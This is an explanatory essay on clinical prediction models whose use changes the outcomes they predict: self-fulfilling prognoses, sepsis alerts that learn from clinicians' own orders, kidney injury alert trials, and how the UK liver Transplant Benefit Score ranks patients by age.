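The first bracket is the change in treatment, and the second is the treatment effect. For patients with fast tumours, treatment goes from 1 to 0 and the effect is 50% minus 30%, so the gap is −20 percentage points, which equals the observed 30% survival minus the predicted 50%. The gap is zero only if treatment does not change or has no effect.

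The proof is sound, but "useless" goes too far. A policy can be valuable for its effects on other outcomes even if, as the theorem shows, it does not change the predicted one. Suppose the centre had done the opposite and treated only fast tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 500 patients would have been spared the side effects of a treatment that did not extend their lives, which is what the experts had asked for.

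The theorem also depends on there being only two kinds of patient. The proof, given in full in the 2023 preprint, relies on each predicted probability then belonging to a single group. A real model may predict 50% survival for several kinds of patient. If losing treatment raises survival to 60% for half of them and lowers it to 40% for the rest, the average is still 50% and the model is still calibrated, although the policy has helped some patients and harmed others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave features with more than two values, and past policies that varied between patients, to future work.

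Real studies also can't establish perfect calibration. Among 500 patients with a predicted survival of 50%, observed survival will often differ from the prediction by 2 percentage points or more by chance alone. A policy that saved 10 of those 500 people would be valuable, but a validation study of that size could easily find no change in calibration.

### Monitoring and retraining

A model's accuracy can fall because doctors used its predictions to prevent harm. Suppose that half of 1,000 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. Without treatment, 200 of them would have one, and a model that separates the two groups would have an AUC of 0.66. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that lowers its risk to 10%. Heart attacks fall to 100, but the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than random scoring, because the two groups now have the same risk. If the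 hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, it could expect heart attacks to rise back to 200.

Retraining could do the same damage. A model retrained on the new records would predict a 10% risk for everyone. If doctors give the drug only to people whose risk is above 20%, they would stop giving it to anyone. Heart attacks would rise again, and a model retrained after that would again identify the high-risk group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider only a single deployment, but they cite work by Perdomo and colleagues and by Liley and colleagues on the effects of repeatedly updating a deployed model.

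At the cancer centre, retraining the model would conceal the harm. The original model's calibration error was a useful warning, because patients with fast tumours were dying more often than it predicted. A retrained model would predict 30% survival for them, which is correct while they go untreated. It would be perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.70, and the centre would have even more reason to consider radiotherapy futile for these patients. The fall in overall survival from 60% to 50% would still be in the records, but neither the new model's calibration nor its AUC would show it.

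*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses this danger for systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. It suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. At the cancer centre, this would keep the prediction for fast tumours closer to the original 50%, but it would not show that radiotherapy caused the difference between 50% and 30%. The article also suggests looking separately at patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. This is more promising here, because their outcomes provide some evidence of the benefit that untreated patients missed. However, doctors may have chosen to treat those patients because they looked stronger, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of treatment.

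Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. They want hospitals to track which treatments patients receive and how patients fare, including in subgroups chosen beforehand.

Such monitoring would have detected the problem at the cancer centre, where radiotherapy use halved and deaths rose. In a real hospital, other changes in care could cause a similar rise or hide one, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns some caregivers to use the model. They offer their table of AUC changes only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper evaluation.

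### Withdrawal of life support after a poor prognosis

Doctors can make self-fulfilling predictions without software. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Doctors' predictions of a low chance of survival correlate strongly with decisions to limit treatment.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, give the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support. Mertens, King and colleagues consider that this can be a highly reasonable decision. But Hans then dies whether or not the prognosis was right, so nobody will find out if it was wrong. His death enters the records as a poor outcome. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling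 prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, warn that machine learning from observational data can systematically carry such self-fulfilling prophecies into clinical practice.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 2025) tried to estimate how often these prognoses might have been wrong. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because unrecorded limits on treatment might have contributed to their deaths.

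Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The results depended heavily on the chance that counted as meaningful:

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
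| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The typical expert estimate of a patient's chance of recovery was below 1%, so the 63.8% doesn't mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had learned to judge prognosis in a system that rarely reveals mistaken prognoses. They did recognise recoverable patients when the researchers included 30 who had in fact survived, and gave each of them a better than 25% chance. The study shows that a death after withdrawal is poor evidence that the prognosis was correct, but it can't show how many of the patients would have lived.

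Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, meaning anything from no symptoms to moderate disability.

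A single early unfavourable sign was sometimes misleading. In the first week, 5 of 29 tested patients who later had a good outcome lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 did. No patient with a good outcome had two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days. This supports the current practice of combining several tests, but zero errors among at most 33 patients is compatible with a true error rate of nearly one in ten.

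The researchers also compared these patients with 39 others they excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. The excluded patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who had poor outcomes with continued care. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who kept receiving life support despite poor test results. These findings suggest that careful prognoses based on several tests are usually right, but they offer less reassurance about decisions made earlier or on weaker evidence. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours, but in the US study a quarter of withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest.

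Evidence from brain injuries is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults* (Chapalain, Huet and colleagues, 2025) covers 45,684 intensive care patients with traumatic brain injury in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 2009 and 2024, the proportion for whom doctors decided to withdraw life support rose from 7.5% to 19.7%, and hospital mortality rose from 25.6% to 35.0%. Both increases remained after adjustment for age and several measures of severity. Over the same period, mortality fell among patients with sepsis and other kinds of trauma.

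Chapalain and colleagues say the rise in deaths "could partly be a self-fulfilling prophecy". They cite another study, TRACK-TBI, in which some patients stayed on life support although they resembled those taken off it. More than a third of these patients were partly independent after six months. Chapalain and colleagues also offer other explanations. Intensive care units may now admit more patients with a very poor outlook so that doctors can assess them properly, and low blood oxygen became more common during the study. The data don't include brain scans or patients' wishes, so they can't be used to separate these causes.

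These studies show that the conditions for a self-fulfilling model already exist, but none of them tested what happens to patients when doctors use a prediction model to decide about life support. A model trained on such records would learn to predict death for patients from whom doctors usually withdraw life support. If doctors then relied on the model, they would withdraw life support more consistently, and fewer patients would continue treatment and show that their prognosis was wrong.

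Delaying decisions is one way to preserve that evidence. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes the protocol for TEMP-CARE, a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest. Doctors may not withdraw life support on the basis of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. The doctor who makes the assessment doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Patients who wake in the meantime show that an early prediction of a poor outcome would have been wrong, but the protocol can't reveal mistakes among those whose life support is withdrawn afterwards.

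## Sepsis alerts: a correct warning about what clinicians already know

Doctors' decisions can change the outcomes that a model learns to predict, as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma. In sepsis prediction, doctors' decisions also enter the model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the hospital's computer records the orders. A model that uses those records then warns the doctor about sepsis. The warning may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful.

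Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection stops organs from working properly. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The paper also cites evidence associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Treatment starts with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which any hospital can give quickly once staff recognise sepsis. A program that detected it before they did could therefore save lives.

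Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released such a program in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a form of logistic regression. Every 15 to 20 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

### When a warning counts as correct

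To train or test a sepsis model, developers have to decide when each past case began, because no instrument records that moment. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, for the first version of its model, Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the time when a clinician intervened as the onset. A model trained on that label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, so it can perform well without ever identifying sepsis before they do.

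Researchers now often use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. In practice, they infer the suspicion from records showing that a patient had a culture taken (a laboratory test for bacteria) and received antibiotics at around the same time. This definition is closer to the disease, but it can place the onset after the time when a doctor would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

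A hypothetical patient arrives at 8:00. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and a lactate test, and at 10:20 the doctor orders antibiotics. The model's score crosses the alert threshold at 10:30, partly because of these orders, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:15. A researcher who uses that time as the label will count the alert as correct and 45 minutes early, even though it came half an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis.

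### Two evaluations at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model reached the alert threshold in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

The team also found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis in total, so about four in five of them received timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in 38 hospital stays for each patient flagged with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. The strongest argument for the model is that a useful alert might have brought treatment forward for those 183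 patients, but the study could not show whether it would have.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases.

The AUC of 0.63 still included predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, removed those predictions. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met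 the sepsis criteria.

For each stay, they took the patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and recalculated the model's performance for three cut-offs:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

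In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the share a hospital would find by flagging patients at random. The AUC fell most when the researchers excluded predictions made after a blood culture order, which doctors may place when they strongly suspect sepsis. The AUC hardly changed when they excluded predictions made after an order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

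Part of the fall, however, occurs because the earlier cut-off leaves fewer scores for patients with sepsis. If a doctor orders a lactate test an hour after a patient arrives, the model has produced only about three scores by then. A patient who stays four days without sepsis or any such order may have nearly 300, and the highest of 300 scores will tend to exceed the highest of three. The earlier cut-off also gives the model less information about the patients who do have sepsis.

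Kamran and colleagues partly addressed this by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier and shorter observation may therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's fall, and its reliance on orders for the rest. This split is rough, but whatever the cause, the Epic model could not pick out patients with sepsis before staff had started to act.

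Sepsis alerts also came late at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas, where about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that a different automated system, at a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, often produced alerts after bedside staff had identified severe sepsis. Routine respiratory therapy set off about 15% of that system's alerts.

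### Clinical judgement as a shortcut

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that training doesn't distinguish information about the patient's body from information about a clinician's response to it. A doctor's order can be an especially strong signal because it reflects things the database lacks, such as how the patient looks. The paper cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that used full records.

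Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary *data leakage*, in which a model uses information that was not yet available when it made its prediction, such as a discharge code. Developers can find leakage by reconstructing what the record contained at each moment. This check would not flag an order for a blood culture, because the order was already in the record at the time of the prediction. The order is a legitimate input for ranking patients who are already under investigation, but a poor basis for claiming that the model can recognise sepsis before anyone investigates.

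Before a hospital uses a model, they want it to check whether the information behind the model's performance exists when staff most need help. They also want it to check whether anyone has shown that the model still performs well when that information is missing or is produced differently, for instance at another hospital.

The second question matters even for a model that uses orders only after doctors have made them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients at one hospital have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that uses only the presence of an order will predict a risk of 30% for patients with one and about 1% for those without, and its AUC will be 0.85. A second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same rate of sepsis, but orders a lactate test for everybody on arrival. The model will predict 30% for every patient there,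 six times the true average, and its AUC will be 0.50, because the order no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion.

Deleting orders from the inputs does not remove every trace of clinicians' suspicion, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often. Yang and colleagues instead recommend choosing in advance an observable sign that clinicians have recognised sepsis, testing the model only on predictions made before that sign, and repeating the test with other plausible signs. The choice of sign affects the result because a note saying "possible sepsis" may come well before the first antibiotic, while a diagnosis code may come days after it. Doctors can also suspect sepsis before anyone records it, so a model that predicts sepsis before an order has not necessarily done so before the doctor suspected it.

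To support the stronger claim that a model recognised a change in the patient's condition before staff did, they ask for a separate judgement of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers could go through the record hour by hour, seeing only what was available at the time, without knowing the model's scores or what happened later. This would show whether an early alert was based on evidence that a careful clinician could have used. Because the review would take a lot of work, they suggest limiting it to a sample of patients. Their paper is a viewpoint with formal arguments, and it doesn't show how well reviewers would agree in practice.

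### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses Sepsis-3 as its training label, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, using scores the software produced during routine care.

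The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The second version also outperformed the first at every site, so the 2024 result applies to an old model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new version's inputs still include medication administration and procedures. Including such inputs therefore doesn't prove that a model depends on them, and researchers have to test for that dependence directly.

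Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

For the sepsis cases that the second version caught, the median time between the alert and the first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. That is enough time to change treatment if staff believe the alert. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that catching about 60% of cases reasonably balances useful alerts against *alert fatigue*, the tendency of staff to ignore alerts when there are too many.

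The alert burden looks heavier when researchers count every high score instead of only the first for each patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* highlights this difference. A patient-level test typically uses a patient's highest score, so it can count a case as caught without showing how often staff would have had to respond. In the four-site study, staff would have had to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number without making them more accurate.

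The label also limits what the good results can show, because it covers only patients who eventually had a culture and antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis clinicians missed, the researchers would count the alert as false.

An alert may also cause the opposite error by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis and can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no increase in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The study also left out some of the earliest cases, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the patients with sepsis.

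### Whether the alerts help patients

These AUCs do not measure whether patients live longer. The four-site study was not designed to test that, and Wong and colleagues call for research on mortality. After the 2024 results, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of the model's positive effect on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This challenge is fair, because a model that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts made staff look again at the right moment, or if the hospital improved its response to sepsis when it introduced the software.

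Some of the evidence for sepsis alerts comes from comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces them. If deaths fall, the alerts may be the reason, but so may new staff, new training or a change in which patients get a sepsis diagnosis. The last is a particular problem because the alerts themselves may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Patients diagnosed with sepsis would then be less ill on average, and their mortality would fall even if nobody's treatment had improved.

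The best-known favourable study is by Adams and colleagues, who reported in 2022 on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals. They studied patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, which deals with much of the timing problem. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer.

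However, the speed at which clinicians confirmed alerts was not randomised. Suppose that 500 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 500 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 30% for the second. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect on survival, 12.7% of the patients with promptly confirmed alerts will die, compared with 17.8% of the others. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only to the extent that the records capture what made some cases confusing. The comparison also does not show what would have happened without the system, because every patient in it had an alert.

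A randomised trial avoids these problems. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes one led by Yasir Tarabichi, in which emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw alerts from Epic's first version. This is better evidence that the alerts could change care than an AUC is, and it is a reason not to conclude from the Michigan results that the first version was useless everywhere. But the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and the pharmacists reported feeling more involved in decisions, so the trial tested a way of organising care as well as a prediction. A hospital that installed the same model but sent its alerts only to busy doctors might not get the same result.

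### Kidney injury: a correct alert without a clear action

Clinicians know what to do about sepsis once they believe an alert, but the treatment for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is often unclear. A computer can easily detect the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove from the blood. Clinicians often overlook it, and fewer than half of cases appear as a diagnosis in the patient's record.

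*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of an alert for the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half of the 6,030 patients who met the definition, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened their record. For the rest, the software recorded when it would have shown the alert but displayed nothing. The alert was almost always correct, since only 11 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

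Clinicians responded to the alert, which gave some of them correct information they had lacked. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the group without alerts, and ordered intravenous fluids and urine tests slightly more often. But patients were no better off on average. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group.

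At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could not find a cause. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts seemed to explain the deaths. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more important care or pushed them to act unnecessarily. They decided to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the data, and just 765 patients were at the non-teaching ones, so the result justifies further study but does not prove that the alerts caused deaths. Still, the hospitals had enrolled patients without consent because an informational alert seemed to carry almost no risk.

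The pop-up linked to a menu of tests but gave no advice about the particular patient. A later trial by the same group, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), instead covered patients taking a drug that might harm their kidneys, which gave clinicians a specific decision to make. Clinicians stopped these drugs significantly more often, and a subgroup of patients had better outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). A benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit across all patients, but it suggests that linking an alert to an action can help.

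An alert that recommends an action won't help patients if the action doesn't work. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a kidney alert combined with recommended care measures in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Care changed, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in deaths across 13 studies with 41,837 patients, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse in patients with alerts. Alerts were also associated with less use of a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, and with more dialysis.

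### What an alert has to specify

The task "predict sepsis" leaves out most of what determines whether an alert will help, including whether staff already know the patient has sepsis. Suppose two alerts each flag 100 patients. The first correctly flags 40 patients with sepsis, but staff are already treating 36 of them. The second correctly flags only 20, but staff have not yet recognised sepsis in 10 of them. The first alert is correct twice as often, but it could lead to earlier treatment for only four patients, compared with ten for the second. Even net benefit, which accounts for the harm of false alarms, would favour the first alert if every correct warning counted equally.

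Developers can count those four and ten patients only if they have specified when a warning would be too late and what staff would have known by then without it. They also need to decide who will receive the alert and what that person should do. A nurse who can't order antibiotics may lose the time gained while looking for a doctor who can. The hospital has to decide how many interruptions it will accept for each additional patient found. If checking an alert takes five minutes, staff need 50 minutes of checking for each patient the second alert finds before they do. That might be worthwhile on a quiet ward but dangerous in an emergency department where the same nurse is watching several unstable patients.

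## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: a choice between values inside the score

Giving a donated liver to one patient means withholding it from others on the waiting list. The UK list had 781 people on it at the end of March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has ranked many patients on the list with the Transplant Benefit Score, a formula that compares how long each person is likely to live with and without the liver on offer.

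The formula comes from statistical regression, not deep learning, but it raises the same problem as the systems in the earlier cases because its designers also had to choose what to predict and how far ahead to look. They chose five years, so however accurate the forecasts are, a liver that would give someone another 35 years counts for no more than one that would keep the same person alive for exactly five.

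### What the scheme covers

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this system for livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The scheme covers about half of the livers offered, but most of those transplanted. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, 4,924 of the 6,623 transplants since the scheme began (74%) used livers from brain-dead donors.

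People whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children and patients who need several organs. Of the remaining livers, 90% go to people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, in order of their scores. The other 10% go to people with less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, based on waiting time instead.

Surgeons can still refuse a liver for the patient at the top of the ranking. Excluding the first wave of Covid-19, the scheme assigned 4,419 livers to the group ranked by score, and 2,389 livers went to a patient identified through the ranking.

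### Need, utility and benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes in its guide to the scheme the three goals that NHS Blood and Transplant considered. A scheme based on *need* gives the liver to the sickest patient, one based on *utility* gives it to the patient who would live longest after the transplant, and one based on *benefit* gives it to the patient whose life the transplant would extend the most.

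With three invented patients, each goal picks a different person:

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 36 months | 34 months |
| B | 12 months | 54 months | 42 months |
| C | 36 months | 58 months | 22 months |

The need rule favours A, the utility rule favours C and the benefit rule favours B. All three use the same forecasts, so better forecasts could not show which rule is right.

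Most national schemes allocate livers by need, which is easy to explain, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant, and some people would consider that a poor use of a scarce organ. Allocating by utility gets the most life from each liver but leaves the sickest people to die waiting, and survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two, but its success is the hardest to measure because it depends on forecasts of survival both with and without a transplant.

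A working group began comparing the options in November 2013. Its instructions, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), were to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the group recommended ranking by benefit. The instructions had already settled much of the argument about values by making survival the only measure of success. A system that shortened the wait for people in great discomfort but little danger of dying would have scored badly, even if it achieved that aim.

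### How the score turns forecasts into days

Two regression models produce the forecasts. One estimates survival on the waiting list from the patient's details, such as age and blood results. The other estimates survival after a transplant and also uses the donor's details, so a patient's score changes with each liver. Each model starts with a baseline survival curve and shifts it up or down by a fixed amount for each feature. Statisticians can read and change these amounts. In May 2023, for example, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though it was a statistically significant predictor.

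The score is, in effect, the number of extra days that a patient can expect to live during the next five years if given the liver:

score = sum, over the next 1,826 days, of (chance of being alive that day with the liver − chance of being alive that day without a transplant)

If a patient has a 90% chance of being alive on a given day with the transplant and a 40% chance without it, that day adds half a day to their score. The highest possible score is 1,826 days, for a patient who would die at once without the transplant and is certain to survive five years with it.

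Like the pneumonia predictions, the forecast of survival without a transplant relies on records shaped by past treatment decisions. Before 2018, centres gave livers to the patients they judged most in need, so those who stayed on the list a long time may have been less ill than their records suggested. A model that learns from them could overstate how long people survive without a transplant, unless its developers correct for this. If centres transplanted younger patients more readily than older ones, the error would be larger for younger patients and would lower their scores.

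### Older patients rank higher

In April 2025, seven patient organisations issued a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asking for a review of how the score treats age. (PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts.) The statement cites a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*.

Attia and colleagues used the records of people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023, together with synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The UK's standard measure of severity, known as UKELD, did not differ by age. Its median was 56 both for patients aged 60 or over and for those aged 25 to 49, and two severity measures used abroad also gave matching medians. The Transplant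 Benefit Score, however, differed greatly:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |

An older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer while still too well to qualify for the list, which requires a UKELD of at least 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not prioritise patients by age.

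These are modelled scores for patients from one unit, so they don't show how many young people across the country lost a liver to someone older. In the monitoring report, the age distribution of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly over the years covered, while the median age of people joining the list barely changed. This is consistent with the score redirecting livers between age groups, but the statistical test doesn't show the direction of the change.

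Nearly all of the difference between the two age groups comes from the forecast without a transplant, where the medians are 598 days apart, compared with 26 days in the forecast with a transplant. Both groups are predicted to live for 86% to 88% of the five years after a transplant, so neither has much room to do better.

Even if every younger patient were certain to survive all five years after the operation, a typical one would still score only 1,826 − 861, or 965. That is well below the older group's median of 1,317, and three quarters of the older patients scored at least 1,116.

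The score therefore measures need much more than its name suggests. The British Liver Trust says that everyone on the waiting list is expected to live at least five years after a transplant. If so, a five-year forecast of survival after the transplant can hardly distinguish between them, and the score mainly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant.

### What the five-year limit leaves out

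Consider two hypothetical patients whose futures are known exactly. Without a transplant, the older one will live 263 days and the younger one 861 days, the medians in the Edinburgh study. With a transplant, the older one will live another 12 years and the younger one another 35. The years each would gain depend on how far ahead the score looks:

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
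|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 15 | 11.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Whole life | 11.3 years | 32.6 years |

The older patient should receive the liver if we count benefit over five years, but the younger patient would gain almost three times as much over a lifetime. Every forecast in the table is assumed to be correct, so forecast errors can't explain this disagreement.

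The charities say that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. They explain that the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, and ask NHS Blood and Transplant to consider giving more weight to years gained beyond the limit now that more data are available. In this example, extending the limit to ten years would leave the older patient's lead at 598 days, because both patients would still be alive after ten years with the liver. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit passes 13.6 years, by which time the older one has died. A modest extension might therefore take a lot of statistical work and leave the ranking much as it was.

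Forecasting that far ahead is difficult because a model that predicts survival over 30 years needs data from patients who had their transplants at least 30 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. The British Liver Trust calls even the present forecasts a "best guess" based on patients in similar situations. But leaving later years out of the score gives each of them a value of zero, which is certainly too low for a 30-year-old who is likely to live for decades. A rough estimate could be closer to the truth, though it would also make the ranking depend more on guesswork.

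Counting a whole lifetime would still require a decision about values. Some people think each year of life should count equally, which favours the young. Others think everyone has an equal claim not to die soon, whatever their age, which favours the person with 263 days left. Someone could also think years far in the future should count for less. An algorithm can apply any of these views, but medical records can't show which is correct.

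### The case for helping the most urgent patient first

A younger patient who misses this liver stays on the list and may have more than two years in which to get another. This is an important point in the scheme's favour, and the comparison between the two patients leaves it out. The policy's definition of benefit also leaves it out, because it subtracts survival without a transplant from survival with the liver.

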